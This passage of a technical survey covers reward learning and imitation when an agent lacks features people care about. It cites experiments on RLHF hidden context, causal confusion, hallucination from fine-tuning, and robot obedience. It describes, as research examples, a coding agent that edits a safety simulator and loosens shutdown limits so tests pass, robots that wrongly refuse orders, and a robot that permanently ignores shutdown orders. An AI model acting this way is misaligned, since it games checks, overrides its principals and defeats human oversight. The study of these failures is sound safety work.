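So the robot's limited view was not the obstacle. The visible features were also enough to express a reward that teaches feeding, such as a reward for copying the successful policy, which used only those features. The remaining explanation for the failure is how the reward model learned.

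Unlike the learned reward, the true reward depends on the food, and it still does when the robot does something new. If the robot tips the spoon, the true reward drops, and training on it steers the robot away from tipping. The learned reward was fitted to old recordings and then frozen, so it may not fall if the robot finds a new way to spill food while bringing the spoon close to the mouth.

The reward model received the spoon's orientation, which could have partly stood in for the food, but it put more weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which Tien and colleagues consider relevant to the true reward. It also put more weight on the distance to the mouth, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

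Here the learned reward was already far from the true one on the training data. Its EPIC distance was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for a reward model that could observe the food. With noisy labels, the EPIC distance had not revealed the problem. But computing this distance requires the true reward, which overseers lack when they resort to comparisons.

A learned reward had reached 97.3% in this test when the food was visible. That figure is less reliable than the other two, because the main feeding experiment, also with a full view, reached only 60.3%. Hiding the food may therefore have caused a drop of about 93 points, or of about 56, which would still be severe.

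### Raters who differ in ways the learner cannot see

A hidden fact can also vary from one rater to the next. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It includes facts about the situation that only the rater observes, the rater's identity and tastes, the instructions the rater was following, and momentary errors of judgment.

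Consider a robot that can serve a dish with nuts or a plain one. Compared with the plain dish, the nuts are worth +1 to 90% of diners and −20 to the 10% who are allergic. The average effect of serving nuts is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1,

so the plain dish is better on average. But 90% of the comparisons favour nuts. A Bradley-Terry model trained on enough of them scores the nuts higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the robot serves nuts to everybody.

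A robot that knew who was allergic would average a utility of 0.9 per diner. One that did not know but maximized average utility would serve the plain dish and average 0. Not observing the allergy therefore lowers average utility by 0.9, the kind of loss that aliasing can always cause, and learning from comparisons lowers it by a further 1.1.

The comparisons would look the same if the allergic diners lost 0.1 instead of 20, and then nuts *would* be better on average. Each diner reports which dish is better but not by how much, so no method can use these comparisons to tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any method that turns comparisons into a single set of scores without using chance will, in some case, fail to rank the options by average utility, even with unlimited data.

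They also identify what the standard method computes instead. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which raters choose a over b, counting p(a, a) as one half. The *Borda count* of an option is its average share against all n options:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b), with the sum running over all options b.

The dish with nuts has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7, and the plain dish has 0.3. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any score to any option, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

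The Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but it may not when there are more. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both of the others by 60 to 40. But every rater prefers B to C, so B's Borda count is 0.63 and A's is 0.57. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned methods for collective decisions, lists the possibility of passing over an option that wins every head-to-head contest as one of the known failures that RLHF inherits.

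Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, B's count would fall to 0.43 and A would win.

Comparisons do recover the ranking by average utility when the hidden context acts like noise that is independent for each option and has the same distribution for all of them. Passing errors of judgment may come close to meeting this condition, but an allergy does not, because it matters only for the dish with nuts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The students who depend on the grants lose a great deal as a result.

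Asking raters for numerical scores would let least squares recover the average. It would also give more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

They propose training the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each option. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden affects how people rate that option. In the version that uses normal distributions, any option that most raters choose over another still gets the higher mean, so the robot would keep serving nuts if it compared only means. The spread matters when the robot is cautious, for example when it judges each dish by a score near the bottom of that dish's range.

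They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. Raters were told to choose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless response in the other. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its training data does not show which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher.

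| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, judging by the lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution reduced the error only after the researchers added caution, but the method did detect the hidden instruction. In the normal-distribution version, the visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture. The figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

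### When raters write what they judge

In the dish example, the allergy affects which dish a diner chooses but not which dishes are on offer. Many chatbot comparisons come from users who type a prompt and then judge the replies, so a user's expertise or purpose can influence both the prompt and the judgment. A variable that influences both what the learner sees and the feedback it receives is a *confounder*. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions, receive more technical answers and also like technical answers more. A reward model could learn to score technical replies to specialized questions higher, although a lay reader with the same question might prefer plain words.

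Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this confounding. Experts and lay readers would still disagree, so hidden context would remain, but the experts' tastes would no longer be tied to the topic.

Random assignment is not enough, because the data must also contain the relevant combinations of features. Complete answers are seldom short, for example, so the data may reveal little about how much raters value completeness and brevity separately. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a reward that gave a weight of one quarter to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in training, then tested on responses where it was negative. Accuracy on those responses fell from 64.5% when the training correlation was 0 to 57.8% when it was 0.9. On new responses like those in training, it fell only from 69.3%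 to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the problem. In the full dataset they drew from, the two qualities had a correlation of 0.63.

They then studied confounding in the HH-RLHF dataset. Raters who judged harmlessness had mostly written prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, while raters who judged helpfulness had mostly asked for assistance. To vary how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt, the researchers used a version of the data in which every prompt had artificial labels for both goals. They also gave the reward model the rater's goal as an input.

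When goal and prompt type always matched in training, all three models tested scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. Their training had given them no chance to learn what a rater concerned with harmlessness wants from a reply to an ordinary request. Including some mismatched cases in training helped. So did giving the model a separate output for each goal and penalizing it when the rater's goal could be inferred from its internal values.

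In these experiments, the confounder was known and labelled. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave open the case where it is unobserved, and suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their goals from background information. Both are ways of observing the missing variable, or at least something that depends on it.

### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

The speed example at the start assumed that spills would rise once the agent began to optimize. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why we can expect a similar effect whenever the things people value compete for limited resources.

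Their world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that rises with some attributes and omits the others, and the robot keeps increasing that objective as far as it can.

Their example is a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below 0.

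| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective improves outcomes at first but eventually makes them worse than they were at the start. The objective rises throughout, so someone tracking only that would see steady progress.

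Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the robot settles on a final state, the omitted attributes are at their lowest possible values. If the robot could lower one any further, doing so would free room to raise an included attribute.

How bad the result is depends on two conditions. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough that the robot ends up at or below a given level of utility. When the first condition holds, such a lower limit exists for any level of utility, however low. This is true for every objective that leaves out at least one attribute and rises continuously with those it includes, and for every method of optimizing it.

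The boundedness condition excludes cases such as one where each unit of revenue always requires giving up one unit of well-being and people value the two equally at every level. A robot could then raise revenue and lower well-being forever without changing people's total utility. The theorem applies when trade-offs get worse, for example because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of the constraint that the attribute uses up. At the start of the recommender example, the sensitivity of revenue is 0.5 and that of well-being is about 0.07, so shifting resources towards revenue raises utility. At the point of highest utility, all four attributes have the same sensitivity.

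They analyse three remedies:

- The robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current value. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain in utility.
- The overseer replaces the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the overseer's checks and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without using what that frees. If it might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once.
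- The two are combined, with an objective that includes the most and the least sensitive attributes at each step. This leads to the best possible state, under the paper's assumptions that utility is concave and the constraint convex.

All three are hard to apply when the agent lacks a feature. A robot that cannot represent well-being has no direct way to hold it constant, and an overseer cannot usefully add it to the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call protecting a large and unknown set of attributes a difficult problem. They also assume that the robot lets the overseer change its objective.

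The theorem's assumptions can fail in ways that favour the overseer. Attributes sometimes support each other, whereas the model assumes they always compete. Better content, for example, can raise both engagement and well-being. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute may be harmless. Real training also stops eventually, perhaps near the point that is best for the overseer.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much an overseer would have to communicate to make a fixed objective safe for a highly capable agent. They consider objectives that score outcomes, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. The threshold lies between the performance of an untrained agent, which is useless but benign, and that of a capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains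 the software for a power grid. Its objective penalizes outages and rewards passed safety simulations, so it loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator to keep the tests passing.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe objective must carry at least D / p bits of information about what the overseer wants. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which it could bring about any one outcome. The bound divides by p because the best outcome may be unattainable, so the objective has to rank many others correctly too. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal has a value of about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, so the overseer would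 need at least 2.3 million comparisons. They expect realistic cases to require vastly more.

The size of the bound depends heavily on those inputs, and nobody has measured them for a real system. The basic theorem also assumes that the agent cannot infer anything about the worth of one outcome from the worth of another, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. In an extended version, the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays very large if the outcomes in a group are about equally attainable.

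They also prove a more encouraging result. However few bits the overseer can send, an agent trained on some objective of that size does better than an untrained one, provided that a penalty keeps it close enough to its starting behaviour. This requires only that some of the equally good untrained policies turn out better than others in practice. The failed penalty in Tien and colleagues' experiments does not contradict this, because the theorem shows only that a suitable pair of objective and penalty strength exists. It doesn't guarantee that a penalty can fix a given learned reward.

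Both papers recommend updating the objective as the agent works. At the power grid, an engineer who checks the shutdown limits as well as the outage count could notice that the limits had changed and correct the coding agent.

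## Imitating someone who sees something different

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the agent's observation. This needs no reward model, but the agent can still rely on the wrong feature. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that the agent may even do worse when it observes more.

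In one example, two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

Suppose the driver stops once every 200 frames and brakes for 20 of them, and the brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous one. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 99% accurate. A rule based on pedestrians could easily score lower, because it is hard to judge who is about to step into the road, and training would then favour the light rule. But once the network is driving, the light comes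 on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so a car that sets off with the light off never stops.

This is *causal confusion*, in which the learner relies on something that accompanied the right behaviour in training instead of on what caused it. The reward misidentification that Tien and colleagues found is its counterpart in reward learning. Such clues are common in recordings of behaviour because an agent's own actions shape its later observations. The clues can become unreliable when a different driver takes over.

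De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V, in which nobody had added a misleading clue. Driving models trained by imitation predicted held-out demonstrations better when they received the car's recent path (perplexity 0.83 versus 0.99 without it, where lower is better). But when they drove in the game, the models with the recent path went only about half as far as those without it and needed more interventions (2.9 versus 1.3). They also had more collisions on average (6.5 versus 3.4), although that figure varied a lot between runs.

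"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports tests on two control tasks and three Atari games in which the expert's previous action was added to the observations. Policies trained to imitate the expert predicted its held-out actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or failed completely.

### Finding out what the demonstrator responded to

Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs the expert used. In MountainCar, one of the control tasks, the two inputs the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its actions, and the planted input shared 0.65 bits. Controlling for the previous state and action does not help, because these almost determine the current state. All three figures then fall below 0.03 bits, so by a standard test none of the inputs would count as a cause.

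De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner intervene. They assume that the observation X consists of n separate variables, each of which either influenced the expert or did not. A candidate causal graph G is then a list of n ones and zeros, and a single network learns a policy for all 2ⁿ of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here ⊙ multiplies each variable by its one or zero, which hides the variables that G leaves out. Training draws a new random G for each example, so the same network learns to brake based on the light under some graphs and based on the pedestrian under others.

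There are two ways to choose between the graphs:

- If the agent can practise, it drives for an episode with one graph and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable adds to the reward, and the agent tries promising graphs more often.
- If an expert is available, the learner collects states in which the graphs lead to the most disagreement, such as a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off. It asks the expert what to do there and keeps the graph that best predicts the answers.

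With practice, the method found the correct variables in both control tasks within tens of episodes. A competing method that matches whole trajectories needed about 1,500 episodes on one of them. Asking the expert also worked in the control tasks and required far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of labels for one task and tens of thousands for the other.

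The Atari games were harder because the learner first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. With practice, the learner did as well in two of the three games as it did with the same compression and no planted clue. Practice also helped in the third game. Asking the expert questions did not work in any of them. The method also did worse when the researchers scrambled MountainCar's variables so that each input mixed causes with the planted clue. The score fell from −137 to −145 with practice and from −140 to −165 with expert questions.

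In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the states in which demonstrations start to help determine which variables to hide from the imitator. Their method requires neither rewards nor questions to the expert, and they prove that under certain assumptions it never hides a variable that influenced the expert.

### Learned masks and human gaze

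In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the search over graphs to a simulated robot with two arms. One arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places during training and were absent from the test. The researchers used a mask that switches individual image features on or off, and they chose the mask by running the robot and recording its reward.

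| Method | Transfers completed, training scene | Transfers completed, cubes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 89% | 23% |
| Learned mask | 96% | 82% |
| Random mask | not reported | 48% |
| Standard imitation, training scenes varied evenly | not reported | 91% |

The robot trained with standard imitation still touched the red cube in 87% of the changed scenes, so it could usually find its target but often failed afterwards. The random mask did twice as well as standard imitation, which suggests that part of the gain came from training with features missing at random rather than from identifying causes. The network has 153,600 image features, so a search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. Varying the number, colour and position of the extra cubes during training worked better than the mask, but this requires knowing in advance what might change.

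A demonstrator's eyes offer another source of evidence. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned each gaze point into a soft spot on the image and added fainter spots for where the player looked just before and after. Training then minimized

cloning error + λ × (difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map),

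where λ sets the weight of the gaze. The trained agent does not need an eye tracker.

In 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, gaze raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 27%. The best competing method raised them by 18%, and combining the two raised them by 33%. Without the printed action, gaze raised scores by 13%. The printed action still hurt performance when gaze was used. In DemonAttack, plain cloning scored 734 without the printed action and 263 with it, and adding gaze raised the 263 only to 437. In driving, the gain from gaze was about 8% on both familiar and new routes, based on one trained model per method.

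Gaze shows where to look in an image, so it is less useful when the misleading clue is in the sequence of frames. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method was not designed for agents that infer their previous action from recent frames and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

### When the imitator never observes the reason

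In all of these cases, the agent's observations included the real cause. Imitation is harder when the demonstrator acts on something the agent never observes. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of learning to drive from drone recordings of a highway. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver was watching.

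In the simplest version, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the recording shows, and the right action depends on the light. The human always acts correctly and earns 1. An imitator that takes each action exactly as often as the human does earns 0.5 on average.

Zhang and colleagues worked out when imitation can succeed. Their test starts with a diagram that has an arrow from each variable to everything it directly influences, and then removes the arrows that leave the action. Imitation is possible if the imitator observes a set of variables, none of them affected by the action, that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. The imitator can then take each action as often as the demonstrator did when those variables had the same values. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee the demonstrator's results in every world that fits the diagram.

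| Diagram | Connection left after deleting the action's arrows | Can the imitator match the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| The tail light influences the driver's action and also the outcome directly | action ← tail light → outcome, with nothing observed on it | No |
| The tail light influences only the driver's action | Only connections that the recorded positions and speeds block | Yes |

In the second diagram, the imitator doesn't know why the driver brakes, but the light affects the outcome only through the driver's action. The imitator can therefore match the driver's outcomes by taking each action as often as the driver does in each recorded situation.

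An imitator may also be able to replace a missing variable with that variable's causes. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a car without a microphone that learns from a driver who reacts to horns. If the surrounding cars determine when a horn sounds, and cameras show all of those cars, the imitator can work out what the driver heard. In the paper's example, removing the side camera cuts the imitator's average reward from 1 to 0.5.

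Extra input can do harm here too. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the recordings included the braking of a car in the next lane. That car's driver also reacted to the unseen tail light, so the braking helped predict the demonstrator's action. But the braking also depended on the weather, which affected the outcome. An imitator that used the braking made its actions depend on the weather in a way that the demonstrator's had not. Its distribution of outcomes differed from the demonstrator's by 0.29, compared with 0.002 for an imitator that ignored the neighbouring car.

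The condition covers every world that fits the diagram, so it can fail even when imitation is possible in a particular one. Zhang and colleagues show that the recorded probabilities sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram alone does not.

For a series of actions, Kumor and colleagues start from the last action and work backwards. Each action must either pass the same test in a diagram where the imitator already takes all the later actions, or no longer affect the outcome once the imitator takes those later actions. The second option lets a later action make up for an earlier mistake. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples where a series of actions passes this test but fails the usual test for estimating its effects, and examples of the reverse.

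### The misleading compass

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests the sequential condition on simulated robots in mazes. In one pair of mazes, a four-legged "ant" walks through wind. The expert observes which way the ant's body faces, but the imitator receives only a compass reading that the wind disturbs. The compass helps predict when the expert turns in the recordings, but the wind is different in the test. In the other pair, a humanoid walks through tremors, and the misleading input is a vibration sensor.

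The researchers ran four imitation methods with all the inputs and again with only the inputs the causal diagram allows, which exclude the compass and the vibration sensor. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Maze | Expert | Best method using the causal diagram | Cloning using the causal diagram | Best method using all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
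| Ant, large | 55.9% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The ant results are clear, but in the large humanoid maze even the expert rarely succeeded, and the differences are within the margin of error. Cloning did worse on longer tasks even with the right inputs, because small errors led the robot into situations that no demonstration covered.

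When the wind matched the recordings, versions with and without the compass earned similar returns, and the compass sometimes helped. An overseer who tested only in those conditions would have no reason to remove it. Tagor and colleagues knew to leave it out because they had the causal diagram, which someone has to supply. The imitator also never recovered the body's direction, so the full condition for imitation was not met, but position, joint angles and speeds were enough for it to navigate.

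### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent with a memory might work out a hidden variable over time. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* how cloning can prevent this. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box gets opened contains the prize.

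Now the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to 1. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. The model's own choice carries no information about the boxes, so the probability should stay at ½. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses P(prize in 1 | action 1), which is 1, where it should use P(prize in 1 | do(action 1)), which is ½. The "do" marks an action set from outside rather than one that arises from the expert's knowledge.

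Feedback does not always correct the mistake. In another of their examples, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.2 for each arm, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, its new probability that arm 3 is best is

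0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33.

Losing has made it *more* confident in arm 3. If it leaves out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, which describe the expert's choices rather than its own, the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each version. The model that counted its own actions settled on a wrong arm in two of them, while the corrected model ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three.

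Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the five-arm problem for 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials at each of many noise levels. The uncorrected learner sometimes matched the expert and sometimes kept repeating its first random choice, and a small change in the noise could switch it between the two. The arithmetic above may explain why. Each pull of a wrong arm multiplies the odds in its favour, relative to the best arm, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, while the feedback divides them by √3 on average, so the error grows by a factor of about 3.5 per pull. A less consistent expert reduces the factor of 6, which fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that cloning worked over a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes.

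An agent's history can provably replace the missing variable under certain conditions. The variable must stay fixed for the whole episode, and its possible values must lead to observations the agent can eventually tell apart. Early mistakes must be recoverable, and the agent must train on histories that its own actions produced, either by practising in the environment or by asking an expert what to do. When these conditions hold, the agent's average performance approaches the expert's as episodes get longer. An icy road could meet these conditions if the driver can test the brakes gently, but a tail light that flickers without leaving a trace cannot.

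Ortega and colleagues describe a suitable form of training. The agent acts, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and the agent learns to predict the expert's answer from a history that contains its own actions. This needs an expert who knows the hidden variable and is available during training. They left open how to train an agent from recorded demonstrations alone. Swamy and colleagues argue that the agent must practice in the environment to rule out this kind of repetition.

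Later work makes progress under further assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates variables that the expert observes but the imitator does not from noise that the expert does not observe, and lets those variables change during an episode. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) uses statistical methods for hidden confounders to learn a history-dependent policy from fixed recordings in this setting.

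### Language models and facts they lack

A language model that continues its own text is in a similar position. Most of its training text came from people who knew things they left out of it. Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat the user's words as evidence about the world and its own earlier words as actions. Otherwise, if it writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat that sentence as evidence that they are. The distinction matters little when the conversation already contains the relevant facts. The menu dialogue is a made-up example, and they did not test a language model.

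The same gap occurs when people write answers for a model to imitate. Suppose a writer knows who designed a certain bridge, but the model can only narrow it down to ten equally likely names. Its best prediction of the writer's answer gives each name a 10% probability. If no writer ever says "I don't know", imitating them doesn't teach the model to say it. When the model picks a name, it states the name as an informed person would and is wrong nine times out of ten.

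Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this concern in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They checked which facts Google's PaLM 2-M could already recall, then fine-tuned it on short questions and answers, varying the share of facts it couldn't recall. The model learned these new facts more slowly than the ones it could already recall. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided much of this increase. The study used one model and short factual answers, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in long responses or in other models.

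Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. When they changed those training answers to admissions of ignorance, the model became more likely to admit ignorance on new unfamiliar questions. To use this method, an overseer must find out what the model knows before writing the answers, because an answer that the writer knows but the model doesn't may teach the model to guess.

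## Corrections and orders the agent cannot make sense of

A robot arm is carrying a cup past a person, and she pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it does have one for distance to the table, and her push happens to lower the arm a little. The robot concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to show how a robot can learn the wrong thing from a correction.

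A standard learning rule produces this result. The robot gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of the path's features, and after a push it updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. If the push reduces the path's total distance from the table by 2 and α is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.2, so high paths cost more from then on. The change in distance to the person never enters the calculation.

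The robot could instead treat the push as noise by setting β, the reliability term in the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues, near 0. It then assumes that she pushes at random, so it learns nothing from the push. It avoids drawing a false conclusion about the table, but the arm still passes too close to her.

Language models can misread feedback in a similar way. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of a chatbot that represents people's preferences on a single scale from honesty to agreement. The chatbot therefore has to treat evidence that people reward agreement as evidence that they don't reward honesty.

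### Why an agent might refuse an order

Orders can also depend on features that the agent lacks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders an action at each step and a robot that decides whether to carry it out. They share a reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, but only the person knows the weights. She is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, as in the choice formula. The robot estimates the weights from her orders and takes the action that scores best under its estimate.

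Milli and colleagues measure the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the average reward it gains compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by refusing some orders. If one order in ten is a mistake that reduces the reward by 5, a robot that recognized and corrected every mistake would gain an average of 0.5 per order.

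When the robot's model is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it does better if the person ever errs. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only optimal orders. A less reliable person leaves more room to improve on obedience, but her orders are noisier evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn from them. The analysis assumes that the robot's actions do not affect which situation comes next.

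The results change when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have. Their autonomy advantage could become negative, which means that a blindly obedient robot would have served the person better. Irrelevant extra features did far less harm. Robots with them obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but their advantage was still positive.

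An example with three actions shows how a missing feature leads to refusal. The visible features below come from Milli and colleagues. Suppose the person also cares about a third feature, which the robot lacks, and that her weights on the three features are 1, 1 and 5.

| Action | Visible features | Hidden feature | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1 | 0 | −(w₁ + w₂) | −2 |
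| B | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ | 2 |

The robot prefers C if w₁ + w₂ is positive and A if it is negative. If the sum is zero, all three actions tie. B is never strictly best, so the robot refuses an order to take it. Each time the robot takes C instead, the person loses 3.

Repeating the order doesn't help. Writing s for w₁ + w₂, the robot expects the person to order B with probability

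1 / (1 + exp(βs) + exp(−βs)),

which is never more than one third. It reaches one third when s is 0, so the more often she orders B, the more the robot concludes that she doesn't care which action it takes. If she orders B a thousand times and C once, the weights that best fit her orders make s slightly positive, and the robot takes C from then on.

A robot with the third feature could explain the orders for B by giving that feature a large weight. If the feature turned out to be irrelevant, further orders would bring its weight towards zero. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

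### Checking the first orders

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that it lacks a feature. Their method uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the person's orders most probable. (They limit the size of the weights because larger weights could otherwise always make an order slightly more probable.) After a single order, a robot that uses this estimate will obey whenever at least one set of weights makes the ordered action best.

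The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. If the answer is almost always yes, it starts acting on its own estimates after the trial. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In the example above, every order for B would count as evidence that the robot's model is wrong. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

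The check assumes that if the robot has every feature people care about, they will rarely give an order that no weights can justify. It also depends on the robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights. A robot that instead averages over all plausible weights may refuse a reasonable first order because of its prior beliefs.

The check is also limited because the visible features may explain orders given for a hidden reason. With ten actions and nine visible features that take random values, for any given action there are almost always weights that make it best. A robot that lacked only the tenth feature would then pass the check with a perfect score.

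*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a robot whose error doesn't show up in its predictions. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a person's reward while working with them.) The robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. During a trial, the person repeatedly chooses the good action, and the robot registers the merged action each time, so its predictions look perfect. After the trial, the robot chooses the merged action itself and performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

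### Estimating how well any reward explains the input

A robot can also look for missing features in demonstrations. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate β along with the weights w. It applies the same choice formula to whole trajectories:

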